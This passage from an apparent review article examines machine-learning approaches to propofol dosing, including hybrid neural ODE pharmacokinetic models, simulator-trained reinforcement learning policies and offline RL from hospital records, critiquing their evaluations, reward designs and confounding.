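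Training begins with the mechanistic part. Schnider's formulas give its parameters directly from age, sex, height and weight. When the parameters are unknown, Meir and colleagues first train a separate network on simulated data to estimate them. They then freeze the mechanistic part and train only the corrections. If both parts train together, it may be easier for the optimiser to fit the data with the correction networks alone than to use the equations. Freezing keeps the equations fixed, but it doesn't limit how far the correction networks can override them. Small starting weights help because they let the equations dominate early in training.

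Bolus dosing makes N1 hard to train. The pump delivers drug only briefly, so u is usually zero and N1, which multiplies u, has almost no data to learn from. Meir and colleagues therefore made sure that at least 15% of the 40-second stretches in each training batch contained an infusion. Another 15% started at time zero, when the body holds no propofol.

### The propofol experiment

Meir and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, for the age, sex, weight, height and prior opioid use of 12,155 patients who had received propofol. They simulated everything else, treating Eleveld's model as the truth and Schnider's as imperfect prior knowledge.

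Each patient had a target effect-site concentration that fell with age:

target = 4 − 0.04·(age − 18) µg/ml

Patients received the drug in 30 mg boluses every 10 seconds until they reached the total dose. Candidate totals ran from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/kg for patients under 55 and from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg for older patients, in steps of 0.1. For each patient, the researchers ran all the candidates through Eleveld's model for 210 simulated seconds and recorded the one that came closest to the target as the correct dose.

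Meir and colleagues then gave the same task to Schnider's equations alone, a pure neural ODE and the hybrid. They measured each model's error as the percentage difference between its dose and the correct one. They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a BMI of 30 or less, and held back a random quarter of the data to test the models on patients similar to those in training. They repeated the training and testing 20 times and averaged the errors.

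| Test patients | Lowest error | Middle | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or under and BMI 30 or less | pure network | hybrid | Schnider's equations |
| Over 60 or BMI over 30 | hybrid | pure network | Schnider's equations |
| Over 60 and BMI over 30 | hybrid | Schnider's equations | pure network |

The pure neural network was the most accurate model in patients similar to those it was trained on, and the least accurate in the patients who differed most from them. The hybrid was slightly less accurate than the pure network in the familiar patients, but it was the most accurate model in both unfamiliar groups.

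A second experiment in the same paper changed the strength of the intervention instead of the population. The models learned how a pendulum responds to a twisting force of 10 to 12 units, then had to predict its motion at 12.5 to 13.5. The hybrid again performed best, although its built-in physics described a simpler pendulum. Meir and colleagues write that a pure network may do better if the equations are very poor, and that a correction may only add noise if the equations are already good.

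### How far the ranking carries over to patients

Schnider's and Eleveld's models both have three compartments and an effect site, and differ only in their volumes and rates, so the hybrid started from an equation of exactly the right form. It would not have this advantage with real patients, because neither model includes the time blood takes to mix or the slowing of circulation after induction.

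Using Eleveld's model as the simulated truth is especially problematic for older patients, because it performed worse than Schnider's model in real elderly patients. On that evidence, a hybrid that matched the simulated truth perfectly would have performed worse in real older patients than the equations it was meant to correct.

The hybrid also had information that the pure network lacked. Schnider's volunteers were as old as 81, so the frozen equations reflected some data from older people, although the hybrid's networks had trained on nobody over 60. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that their unfamiliar groups were absent only from the networks' training data. A fairer comparison would use a network pretrained on concentrations simulated from Schnider's model. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the hybrid structure from the benefit of the extra data.

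No hospital could supply the data used to train the networks, which consisted of plasma and effect-site concentrations at half-second intervals for thousands of patients. The studies behind Eleveld's model collected about 15 blood samples per person, and nobody can sample the effect site.

The narrow range of candidate doses would also make a dangerous failure look like a small dosing error. For a patient over 60, the candidates run only from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg, so even a model with nonsensical predictions could overdose the patient by at most 50%. If the correct dose were equally likely to be any of the six, a random choice would be off by about 16% on average, and always choosing 1.2 mg/kg would be off by about 12%.

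For many older patients, the correct dose may also be the lowest on the list, 1.0 mg/kg. In an example from the paper's appendix, a 68-year-old woman has a target of 2.5 µg/ml and a best dose of 1.3 mg/kg. The printed formula gives her a target of 2.0 µg/ml, which about 1.0 mg/kg would reach. It gives an 80-year-old a target of 1.5 µg/ml, which would require less than the lowest listed dose. Either the formula or the example is wrong. If the example is wrong, a model that badly overestimated concentrations in very old patients would still pick 1.0 mg/kg and be scored as correct.

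The experiment covers three and a half minutes. The body removes little propofol in that time, so errors in clearance, which build up over an hour or more, have little effect on the results. The pure network might also have performed worse in a longer test, because it tracked only the plasma and effect-site concentrations. After a long infusion, two patients can have the same plasma concentration but very different amounts of drug in muscle and fat, so their concentrations will then fall at different speeds.

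The method assumes that doses follow a schedule fixed in advance, as all the doses in the experiment did. A closed loop might correct some of the hybrid's errors, or it might push the patient into states absent from the networks' training data, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

Finally, the size of a dosing error does not measure harm. The score weights a 20% overdose and a 20% underdose equally, though the overdose is usually more dangerous for a frail 80-year-old. The simulation did not include blood pressure or BIS. Better individual predictions also may not improve care much. Absalom and Schnider describe a randomised trial with 100 patients in which some anaesthetists received continuous advice on the target concentration from a model that adapted to the patient's response. The advice did not improve control of the depth of anaesthesia.

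### Learned models and measured concentrations

Researchers have tested learned models of other drugs against real blood samples. *Latent Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues, 2026) studies tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of transplanted kidneys. Doctors need to know a patient's total exposure to the drug over a dosing interval but can usually take only two or three samples. The model uses neural networks instead of drug equations. One network turns the samples and patient details such as genotype into a starting state, another gives the state's rate of change, and a final step converts the result into a concentration.

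On 178 concentration profiles from the development data, the model's typical error was 7.99%, against 9.24% for a standard Bayesian method. On 75 profiles from a separate dataset, it was 10.82%, against 11.48% and 11.54% for two standard methods. Maurel and colleagues call these results comparable. The model's advantage shrank from 1.25 percentage points to about 0.7 in new patients. In their simulations, reported in the conference abstract *Latent neural ODE for model informed precision dosing*, the model stayed accurate when the simulated biology departed from the standard equations, but it gained nothing when the equations were correct, with an error of 16.7% against 16.6%.

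Hybrids have also had mixed results on measured data. In *Comparing scientific machine learning with population pharmacokinetic*, Valderrama (2025) tested a hybrid on data for two cancer drugs. The hybrid predicted concentrations more accurately than the conventional model for fluorouracil, but slightly less accurately for sunitinib. Machine learning without drug equations could not describe either dataset adequately.

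Remifentanil is the closest case to propofol. Its standard pump model, by Minto and colleagues, was built from data on 65 non-obese adults, and Vandemoortele and colleagues point out that it uses the same faulty lean-mass formula as Schnider's. In *Machine Learning Prediction and Validation of Plasma Concentration–Time Profiles*, Iwata, Kageyama and Handa (2025) tried eight learning methods on remifentanil, none of them a hybrid. They generated 10,000 virtual patients from Minto's equations and sorted them into ten clusters by age, lean mass and drug concentration. They then trained the methods on the cluster most similar or least similar to the one used for testing.

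The similarity of the training patients mattered more than their number. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.0099 after training on 50 patients from the similar cluster and 0.0357 after training on 1,000 from the dissimilar one. The other two methods in the top three for accuracy also combine decision trees and showed the same pattern. The neural network was less accurate than all three.

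Iwata and colleagues also used real concentrations from 64 people. The random forest's error was 0.041, against 0.051 for a conventional model, but the comparison was uneven. The forest was trained on other people's concentrations at the same times it had to predict, while the conventional model had only two concentrations per person. The forest also needs two blood samples from each new patient, one taken well after the infusion has ended, so a pump could not use it to choose a dose during an operation.

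### Good forecasts from a model that misjudges the drug

A model can predict a patient's readings well and still be wrong about what a different dose would do. In *Hybrid2 Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) found this in people with type 1 diabetes. Their hybrids generally predicted blood glucose after exercise better than a detailed physiological simulator or pure networks. They then tested whether each model could identify which of three possible interventions would have the largest effect. Random guessing gets this wrong 67% of the time, and most of the hybrids and pure networks did no better. These errors became more common as networks replaced more of the equations.

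People with diabetes take insulin when they eat, so insulin and carbohydrate appear together in the records, and a network trained on them can attribute the effect of one to the other. One hybrid predicted that eating 100 g of carbohydrate would leave glucose lower than eating nothing. Zou and colleagues added a training penalty for ranking interventions in an order known to be wrong, and the same hybrid then ranked them correctly.

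Anaesthetic records can mislead a network in a similar way, through what Absalom and Schnider call the drug titration paradox. Anaesthetists raise the propofol target in patients who remain too lightly anaesthetised, so across more than 4,500 patients, higher concentrations were associated with less effect. A network trained on such records could learn that propofol makes anaesthesia lighter. Absalom and Schnider argue that researchers must not use titrated clinical data to model how dose determines effect, and recommend studies with fixed doses.

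Meir and colleagues avoided the problem of titration because their simulated doses did not depend on how the patient responded. A hybrid trained on hospital records would not have this protection, but an engineer could check its separate infusion term directly by calculating 1 + N1 for many combinations of age, weight and drug level, and reject the model wherever the result is negative or implausible. The link from concentration to BIS needs its own check because most of the harm from titration occurs there.

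### Drug concentrations in a blood-pressure forecast

The hypotension model by Nagaraj and colleagues combines equations and a network more loosely. The drug equations run unchanged, and the network receives the resulting effect-site concentrations of propofol and remifentanil, along with blood pressure and heart rate. It uses 30 minutes of data to forecast whether blood pressure will drop below 65 mmHg during a ten-minute window that starts five minutes after the data end.

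If pressure already falls below the limit during the five-minute gap, the network only has to recognise a drop under way, so Nagaraj and colleagues removed such cases. When they put them back into the training data, the network had three times as many examples, but its score on a test that still excluded them fell from 0.74 to 0.61. They argue that including such cases has also inflated published results for other hypotension forecasts.

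Given only the drug concentrations and the patient's age, sex and build, the model scored 0.63, so the drug history has some predictive value by itself. But the concentrations are estimated with drug equations. If these underestimate the propofol in an elderly patient, the forecast starts from the same underestimate. The data also came from a single centre in Seoul where the average BMI was 23, so it is unclear how the model would perform in obese patients.

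The forecast also raises far too many false alarms to control a pump. It caught 72% of the periods that led to low blood pressure, but only about one alarm in eight was correct. With one check a minute, it raised 21 false alarms an hour. If a controller cut the propofol at every alarm, each false alarm would needlessly bring the patient closer to waking.

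## Dosing policies trained on simulated patients

A policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) chooses the dose itself, whereas a hybrid model predicts the effect of a dose that an anaesthetist or a separate controller has to choose. The policy's first doses are more or less random, so developers train it on simulated patients. Simulation is fast enough that Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, trained a policy on 50 million simulated sessions of 83 minutes each in about a week on a desktop computer.

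### One training run

Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to train a deep neural network to dose an anaesthetic in a simulated closed loop. Each round of training begins with a patient whose parameters the computer draws at random:

| Parameter | Generic patient | Range |
|---|---|---|
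| Age | 30 years | 18 to 90 |
| Height | 170 cm | 160 to 190 |
| Weight | 70 kg | 50 to 100 |
| ke0, the rate of equilibration between blood and brain | 0.17 per min | 0.128 to 0.213 |
| C, the effect-site concentration with half the maximum effect | 2.5 µg/ml | 2 to 6 |
| γ, the steepness of the Hill curve | 5 | 5 to 9 |

Schnider's formulas convert age, height and weight into the constants of the three compartments. The Hill curve then converts the effect-site concentration into a level of unconsciousness from 0 (awake) to 1 (no brain activity), which is roughly the BIS scale reversed. The simulator adds random noise to each reading.

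Every five seconds the policy receives four numbers: the gap between the measured level and the target, the change in the measured level over the past 30 seconds, the target itself, and a forecast of how much the effect-site concentration would change over the next 30 seconds if the pump stopped. The forecast accounts for drug still on its way to the brain. It uses drug equations set to the generic patient, because the policy has no access to the simulated patient's true parameters. A small network with 898 weights converts the four numbers into a probability of infusing. During training, the pump gives 8.35 mg with that probability and otherwise gives nothing.

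A simulated operation lasts 10,000 seconds, almost three hours, and has four different targets in turn. The reward for the whole operation is:

r = −Σ |y* − y|

Here y* is the target level of unconsciousness and y the true level at each of the 2,000 steps. A policy that stayed 0.05 away from the target throughout would score −100. No policy can reach the maximum score of zero because the drug takes minutes to act.

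The update uses the cross-entropy method, which trains the policy to imitate its own best attempts. The computer runs 16 operations on the same patient with the same targets. They turn out differently because the doses are partly random. The computer keeps the best 30%, about five operations, and calculates a loss for each:

L = −Σ [a·log π + (1 − a)·log(1 − π)]

In this formula, a is 1 if the pump infused at that step and 0 if not, and π is the probability the policy assigned to infusing. If π was 0.4 and the pump infused, that step adds 0.92 to the loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. If this raises π to 0.45 for the same observation, the step adds only 0.80. The update also reinforces any bad doses in a good operation, but over thousands of operations, helpful doses appear more often in the best ones. All 16 operations use the same patient because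 otherwise the best operations would mostly be those on the patients who are easiest to control.

The computer then draws a new patient and repeats the process, up to 4,000 times. That makes up to 64,000 simulated operations, or about 20 years of anaesthesia.

Schamberg and colleagues got their best test results when they replaced the random draw with a continuous infusion, so that a probability of 0.15 became 15% of the pump's maximum rate of 100 mg/min. In 1,000 simulated patients, the policy's median absolute performance error was 1.7%, against 3.4% for a PID controller. Researchers use the same measure of inaccuracy for TCI pumps, but apply it to drug concentration instead of level of unconsciousness. At a target of 0.5, these errors are roughly one and two BIS points. The policy was at least 5% off target for 6.0% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the PID controller.

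### Continuous doses and nine recorded operations

In *Continuous action deep reinforcement learning for propofol dosing during general anesthesia* (2022), Schamberg, Badgeley and colleagues trained a policy that could choose any infusion rate from the start. An "actor" network assigns probabilities to the possible infusion rates, and a "critic" network estimates how favourable the patient's current state is. If a dose leads to a better result than the critic predicted, training makes that dose more likely. The actor therefore gets feedback on individual doses, whereas the cross-entropy method scores only whole operations.

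The new policy's median error in simulation was 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for a PID controller. But its errors varied more between patients (±1.8 points, compared with ±1.1), so it may not have done better for every simulated patient.

The group then fed the policy recorded readings from nine real operations and compared its recommended doses with those the anaesthetists had given. According to MIT News' *Research advances technology of AI assistance for anesthesiologists*, the doses matched closely in most tests once the patient was unconscious, but the policy was not well suited to induction. The policy changed the dose as often as every five seconds, while the anaesthetists typically changed it every 20 to 30 minutes.

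A policy's agreement with recorded doses does not show that it can control anaesthesia, because the recorded readings result from the anaesthetist's doses and the policy's recommendations cannot change them. Suppose an operation ran steadily at the target on 10 mg/min. A well-tuned controller would recommend about 10 mg/min throughout, but so would one that reacted five times too strongly to every error, since there was hardly any error to react to. If the second controller were connected to a pump, it could make the BIS swing, and each swing would lead to another wrong dose. These swings cannot occur when the policy is run on recorded data. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the record doesn't show what the policy's dose would have done. Replays can still reveal gross faults, such as recommending a large dose for a patient who is already too deeply anaesthetised.

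### How the reward shapes risk

The 2020 reward gives equal weight to errors above and below the target. So does the one in Moore and colleagues' work, which is simply −|BIS error|. Neither includes blood pressure. In the following invented example, two policies treat the same frail patient, with a BIS target of 50:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | 42 | 59 |
| Propofol | 8 mg/min | 5 mg/min |
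| Mean arterial pressure | 58 mmHg | 72 mmHg |
| Penalty for BIS error alone | 8 | 9 |
| Penalty for BIS error, plus 0.5 per mg/min of propofol | 12 | 11.5 |
| Penalty for BIS error, plus 1 per mmHg below 65 | 15 | 9 |

Both policies keep the BIS between 40 and 60. Policy A scores better under the symmetric penalty, although it leaves the simulated patient's blood pressure below the usual lower limit of 65 mmHg. Adding a small penalty for propofol use puts the other policy narrowly ahead, and adding a penalty for low blood pressure puts it clearly ahead.

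The penalty for propofol use can also be set too high. At 10 points per mg/min, policy B would have a total penalty of 59. A third policy that gave 4.3 mg/min and let the BIS drift up to 65 would have a total of 58, the lowest of the three, even though its patient would be at risk of awareness.

The 2022 study tried three rewards. MIT News reports that the policy sometimes gave too much propofol when training included no penalty for dosing, and sometimes too little when training penalised only overdoses. The best version, which penalised every dose, learned faster than the other two and kept patients closer to the target, with a median bias of 1.1%. This is a little surprising, since a penalty on drug use conflicts with the goal of accuracy. One possible reason is that propofol can't be removed once given, and a slight overdose affects the reward only over the following minutes, whereas a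 penalty on the dose gives the network immediate feedback.

A propofol dose that one patient tolerates may lower another's blood pressure too far, so using less propofol does not guarantee a safe pressure. Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad (2015), in *Closed-loop control of anesthesia and mean arterial pressure using reinforcement learning*, therefore based the reward on a weighted combination of the errors in BIS and arterial pressure, and tested the policy on 30 simulated patients. But propofol alone can't control both. If a patient needs 5 mg/min to stay unconscious but can tolerate only 4, the policy can't meet both goals. The weights determine which one it favours, so whoever sets them makes that choice in advance for every patient. An anaesthetist could instead give a second drug to raise the pressure.

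### What random parameters can and cannot cover

Domain randomisation is the practice of varying a simulator at random. In the 2020 study, it produced simulated patients who differed widely in sensitivity. The slope of the Hill curve at its midpoint is γ/(4C), so the level of unconsciousness there changes at a rate of 0.21 per µg/ml in the least sensitive patient and 1.13 per µg/ml in the most sensitive. A policy that reacted strongly enough for the least sensitive patient would cause swings in the most sensitive one and lose reward. Training therefore favours policies that either give doses that work reasonably well for everyone or infer a patient's sensitivity from the readings. Schamberg and colleagues suggest that their policy may infer sensitivity to some extent, since it takes into account how the level of unconsciousness has responded to recent doses.

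The randomisation that produces this tolerance also makes learning harder and tends to make policies more conservative, according to *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025), an engineering paper on powertrains. In anaesthesia, a conservative policy might take longer to put a patient to sleep or respond too weakly to an incision.

Even within the training ranges, the 2020 policy did worse in patients with a low C, who need the least propofol. The simulator also drew each parameter independently, so a 90-year-old was as likely as a 20-year-old to need 6 µg/ml for half the maximum effect, although older patients tend to need less.

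Some real patients fall outside the ranges. The range for ke0 is the generic value plus or minus 25%, which Moore and colleagues also used for training. But Moore and colleagues cite measurements by Doufas and colleagues in 18 healthy volunteers that ran from 0.08 to 0.25 per minute. At 0.08, the drug concentration in the brain takes almost nine minutes to close half the gap with the concentration in the blood, compared with about five and a half minutes in the slowest simulated patient.

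Wider parameter ranges can't make up for a mechanism missing from the simulator. In Schamberg's simulator, doubling the dose always doubles the concentration. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' equations, propofol reduces the heart's output, so high concentrations slow the drug's own distribution and removal. No combination of values in Schamberg's table produces that behaviour, so the policy could not have learned to allow for it.

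The 2020 simulator also leaves out remifentanil and surgery. If an anaesthetist raised the remifentanil dose during an operation, the patient would suddenly need less propofol, and the policy was not trained on such changes. Each simulated patient's parameters also stay fixed for the whole operation. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) list changes within a patient as future work in the slides for their December talk, *Automating Anaesthetic Delivery with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

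Moore's simulated test was more demanding in this respect. The researchers trained the policy on a single simulated 21-year-old man, varying only his ke0 between sessions. The 1,000 test patients differed in build, age and sensitivity, and the simulator added surgical events of random size and timing. Most of these events roused the patient, and about a fifth deepened the anaesthesia. The simulator also added noise to the readings, with a standard deviation of 3 BIS points. The policy's median error was 3.3%. This is better evidence of tolerance than a test on patients from the training ranges, but the researchers had not checked their model of patient variation against real patients. In later tests on volunteers, the errors were larger at a BIS target of 40.

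### Whether the PID controller had a fair chance

*Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient* (Moore, Quasny and Doufas, 2011) had reported a result similar to the 2020 one. During maintenance, its learned policy had a median error of 3.75%, compared with 8.6% for a PID controller, and kept the BIS within five points of the target 80% of the time, compared with 57%. The policy was slower at induction but overshot less.

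Almost all of the PID controller's error in 2011 was bias. The BIS was typically 8.5% below target, or about four points at a target of 50, which means anaesthesia was too deep. The PID controller in the 2020 study also kept anaesthesia consistently a little too deep, and its bias was about as large as its total error. The controller's accumulated sum should remove a steady offset, so a persistent offset suggests that the researchers tuned the controller or limited the sum poorly. Better engineering might have fixed this.

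For the 2020 comparison, Schamberg and colleagues tuned the PID controller with a rule that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942. An engineer raises the controller's response until the loop oscillates steadily, then calculates the three weights from the strength of that response and the period of the oscillation. The group applied the rule only to the generic patient, whose C is 2.5 µg/ml, whereas the average simulated patient's is 4. The policy, by contrast, had trained on thousands of patients drawn from the same ranges as the test patients. The group acknowledges that a different tuning method might have improved the PID controller. *Optimized PID control of propofol and remifentanil coadministration for general anesthesia* uses one alternative, particle swarm optimisation. This method scores many candidate settings on a whole set of simulated patients and moves them towards the best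 ones found so far.

Both controllers in the 2020 study were tested on the same patients, but they received different information. The PID controller used only the error, while the policy also had the forecast of the effect-site concentration. The researchers attribute the policy's advantage to these richer observations. Their plots show that the trained policy switches between infusing and not infusing along an almost straight line defined by the error and the forecast. An engineer could give a conventional controller the same forecast and a similar rule. The study didn't test such a controller, so its results can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of the forecast.

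The simulated patients also followed Schnider's equations in both training and testing, and the forecast used the same equations. The low error therefore measures how well the policy controls a familiar simulator. Another advantage of conventional controllers, which the error figures don't measure, is that engineers have established methods for checking their stability. In their slides, Schamberg and colleagues list "No formal analysis" for deep RL.

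### Simulation studies of 2025 and 2026

Recent simulators include more of what happens in an operating theatre. *AReS* (Merlo, Trovo and Metelli, 2025) presents an open-source simulator with four drugs: propofol, remifentanil, norepinephrine (which raises blood pressure) and rocuronium (a muscle relaxant). It also models disturbances and differences between patients.

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control* describes a policy that was trained in the AReS simulator and sets both propofol and remifentanil doses. The reward covers depth of hypnosis, stable circulation and drug use. The policy was compared with a PID controller tuned by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far. It performed about as well as the PID controller, though on a broader task than the one used to tune that controller. This result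 is much more modest than the twofold advantages reported in 2011 and 2020, and it fits the suspicion that those depended partly on weak tuning. An analysis of which inputs influenced the doses showed that the policy behaved in line with AReS's equations. This is good evidence that the policy learned the simulator correctly, but it was also tested in AReS, so any error in the simulator would have gone unnoticed. Conventional designs are improving as well, and the one Castañeda and colleagues published in October 2026 covers propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium.

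Other groups learn the simulator from data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, trained a random forest on records of general and thoracic surgery. The forest takes 15 values, including BIS, blood pressure, heart rate, drug concentrations and the total volume of each drug so far, and predicts what nine of them will be 30 seconds later. They then trained two policies in this simulator, one for each drug, with a shared measure of success. The forest can reflect patterns in real operations that the standard drug equations leave out.

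Simulating patients with a random forest also brings new risks. The forest predicts by averaging outcomes from similar moments in its training data. For a dose far larger than any anaesthetist gave, it still averages outcomes that followed ordinary doses, so a policy could overdose a simulated patient without the simulation showing the harm. Because of the drug titration paradox, a forest trained on anaesthetists' records may also underestimate the drug's effect, and a policy could then cut the dose with little penalty in simulation.

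In *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control of Anesthetics in TIVA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-drug policy in a random-forest simulator, and it used about half the total dose that clinicians did. Clinicians may well give more than necessary, partly as a margin against awareness. But if the reduction applied equally to propofol, a patient at 3 µg/ml would drop to 1.5 µg/ml, the bottom of the range that covers the middle 95% of patients in the records cited by Absalom and Schnider. Most patients need more than that, and a simulator that overestimates the effect of propofol would not reveal the problem. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (Zarei and Torgerson, 2025) found that most studies in the field still relied on simulation or past records, and that only a few had gone on to prospective tests in patients.

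## Dosing policies learned from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning avoids a simulator's errors by learning from records of real patients. But the records show only what followed the doses clinicians chose, and the program can't test other doses.

### What a recorded case contains

Cai, Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to apply offline RL to records of real anaesthesia when they published *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* in 2023. They collected 6,303 brain operations from West China Hospital and kept the 1,293 with usable propofol records. These last more than three and a half hours on average, with one entry per minute. The program receives each minute as four items:

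| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| State, s | 19 values, including age, weight, recent blood pressures, the dose of the opioid sufentanil and a target pressure |
| Action, a | propofol rate, as a fraction of the highest rate in the data |
| Reward, r | +1 if mean arterial pressure is within 15% of the target, +0.5 if within 30%, −1 otherwise, minus a penalty for propofol |
| Next state, s′ | the same 19 values a minute later |

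Hospital records don't include a reward, so Cai and colleagues had to define one, and theirs has serious gaps. It leaves out BIS, so a dose that lets the patient wake is penalised only if blood pressure also changes. The target is the patient's own average pressure over the whole operation, which nobody knows until the operation ends. If a patient averaged 55 mmHg, the policy would get the full reward for keeping pressure at 55, well below the usual limit of 65. Cai and colleagues also wanted the policy to save propofol when pressure is near the target, but their formula multiplies the dose by the distance from the target, so the penalty grows far from the target and disappears at it.

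### How the program values a dose

The program learns a value Q(s, a) for each dose in each state. This is the total future reward it expects if the patient receives dose a now and the policy chooses every later dose. Training adjusts the values until they satisfy:

Q(s, a) = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

The discount γ is just below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. The maximum is over every possible dose in the next state, including doses that clinicians rarely gave.

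Suppose three doses all have a true value of 10. Two are common, and the program estimates their values at 9.8 and 10.1. Only a few patients received the third, and they happened to do well, so its estimate is 14. The equation uses the maximum, 14, and carries the error back to the state a minute earlier, then to the one before that. A policy training in a simulator would try the third dose, get a worse result than expected and lower the estimate, but a policy learning only from records can't try the dose, so the error remains. When Cai and colleagues trained a conventional algorithm on their records without safeguards, its doses differed from the anaesthetists' by 79% on average.

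Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training loss:

α·[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded dose)]

The first part is close to the highest value in that state, so training lowers the estimated value of whichever dose looks best. The second part raises the estimated value of the dose the anaesthetist gave. If the anaesthetist gave the dose valued at 10.1, the bracket equals 3.9, and it falls to 1.0 if the estimate of 14 drops to 10. With this penalty, the average difference from the anaesthetists' doses shrank to 8.9%.

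Cai and colleagues then constrained the policy as well. One network predicts the state that a proposed dose would lead to, and a second infers which dose an anaesthetist would have given to move the patient from the current state to the predicted one. Training penalises any mismatch between the proposed and inferred doses, and the difference fell to 7.9%. Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler rule for the anticoagulant heparin. Their policy may choose a dose only if the estimated probability that clinicians would give it is at least a set fraction of the probability for their most likely dose. If clinicians give their most common dose half the time and the fraction is 0.1, the rule excludes any dose they give less than 5% of the time.

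Both methods make the estimates safer by keeping the policy close to existing practice, which also limits how much it can improve. The policy of Cai and colleagues gave an average of 3.72 mg/kg/h of propofol, compared with 3.92 for the anaesthetists. The group reports that two experienced anaesthetists may differ by 1 mg/kg/h on the same case. The constraint also treats common doses as safe, so the policy can learn a bad habit if it is widespread.

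In 2025, Li and colleagues extended offline learning to propofol and remifentanil together, using 550 general and 459 thoracic operations from VitalDB, a public database from Seoul. Their method gives each drug its own value network and combines the two values so that training can divide the credit for a good BIS between the drugs. Rare doses are a bigger problem with two drugs, because ten levels of each give a hundred combinations and clinicians use few of them. Yet the offline version uses the ordinary update, with no conservative penalty or constraint to keep doses close to recorded practice.

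In general surgery, the anaesthetists' BIS was typically 21% away from a target of 50, against 9% to 14% for the seven offline policies. In thoracic surgery, it was 22% away, against 19% to 21% for the policies. The comparison is biased in the policies' favour because the anaesthetists' figures come from real patients, while the policies' come from the group's random-forest simulator, which averages out much of the noise. An anaesthetist who deliberately held a patient at 45 would also be given an error of 10%. The offline method that did best in thoracic surgery did worst in general surgery, so the ranking gives little guidance on which method to use.

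### When the records point the wrong way

The drug titration paradox distorts the apparent effect of even the doses that clinicians give every day. In an invented example, half of 200 patients are light sleepers who need more propofol than usual. Anaesthetists notice this and mostly give them the higher of two doses.

| Patients too lightly anaesthetised | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
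| Ordinary patients | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Light sleepers | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The higher dose works better in both groups. But if the records don't identify the light sleepers, a model can learn only from the bottom row, where the higher dose appears to make anaesthesia lighter. This is confounding, which occurs when the reason for choosing a dose also affects the outcome. Frailty can also bias the records, because anaesthetists give frail patients less propofol and frail patients die more often. A model may then learn that small doses are dangerous.

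Data from ten times as many patients would produce the same percentages. The conservative penalty doesn't help either, because both doses are common in the records. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that conservative algorithms cannot correct confounded effects in the data, although they reduce guesswork beyond it.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured the problem in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The policy chose among six drug strategies for preventing clots, and its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later. It appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The advantage shrank to 0.0025, which chance could easily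 explain (p = 0.29). The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, but Rhee cautiously estimates that loss at 27%, much less than the 75% fall in the advantage. Rewards based on BIS or blood pressure could have the same weakness, since both depend on the patient as well as the dose.

Data preparation can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Hospital readings arrive at irregular times, so most groups sort them into equal intervals. To keep later readings from influencing earlier decisions, they may pair the doses in one interval with readings from the interval before. Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:20. With hourly intervals, the insulin change is paired with readings from before 10:00, and the high glucose appears to follow the insulin. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of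 clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin changes that shared an interval in intensive-care records. Propofol acts within minutes, so an hourly record could hide several rounds of dose and response.

### Rewarding pain relief, with and without survival

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, January 2026) tested how the choice of reward changes a policy. It used 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. Every hour, the policy receives vital signs, laboratory results and scores for pain, consciousness, agitation and delirium. It recommends doses of opioids and sedatives (propofol, dexmedetomidine and benzodiazepines such as midazolam). Because one hour's readings don't show how a patient reached that state, a recurrent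 network summarises the earlier hours.

The reward for a whole stay is:

r = −wp·(average pain / maximum pain) − wd·(1 if the patient died, otherwise 0)

The reward penalises pain with weight wp and death with weight wd, counting deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Policy A was trained on pain alone, with wd set to zero, and Policy B on pain and death, with wd ten times wp. If wp is 1, a patient who dies after a stay with pain at 20% of the maximum gets a reward of −0.2 under Policy A, which is higher than the −0.4 for a survivor whose pain averaged 40%. Under Policy B, the patient who dies gets −10.2 and the survivor −0.4. Both policies were trained with a penalty for departing from the clinicians' doses, and the researchers held out 20% of stays for testing.

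For each test stay, Romero-Hernández and Camara calculated how closely the clinicians' doses matched each policy's recommendations. They then correlated this agreement with pain and death.

| | Policy A (pain only) | Policy B (pain and death) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as other illnesses increased | more opioid, less propofol | less opioid, sustained propofol |
| Where clinicians' doses matched the policy more closely, pain was | lower | lower, with a stronger link |
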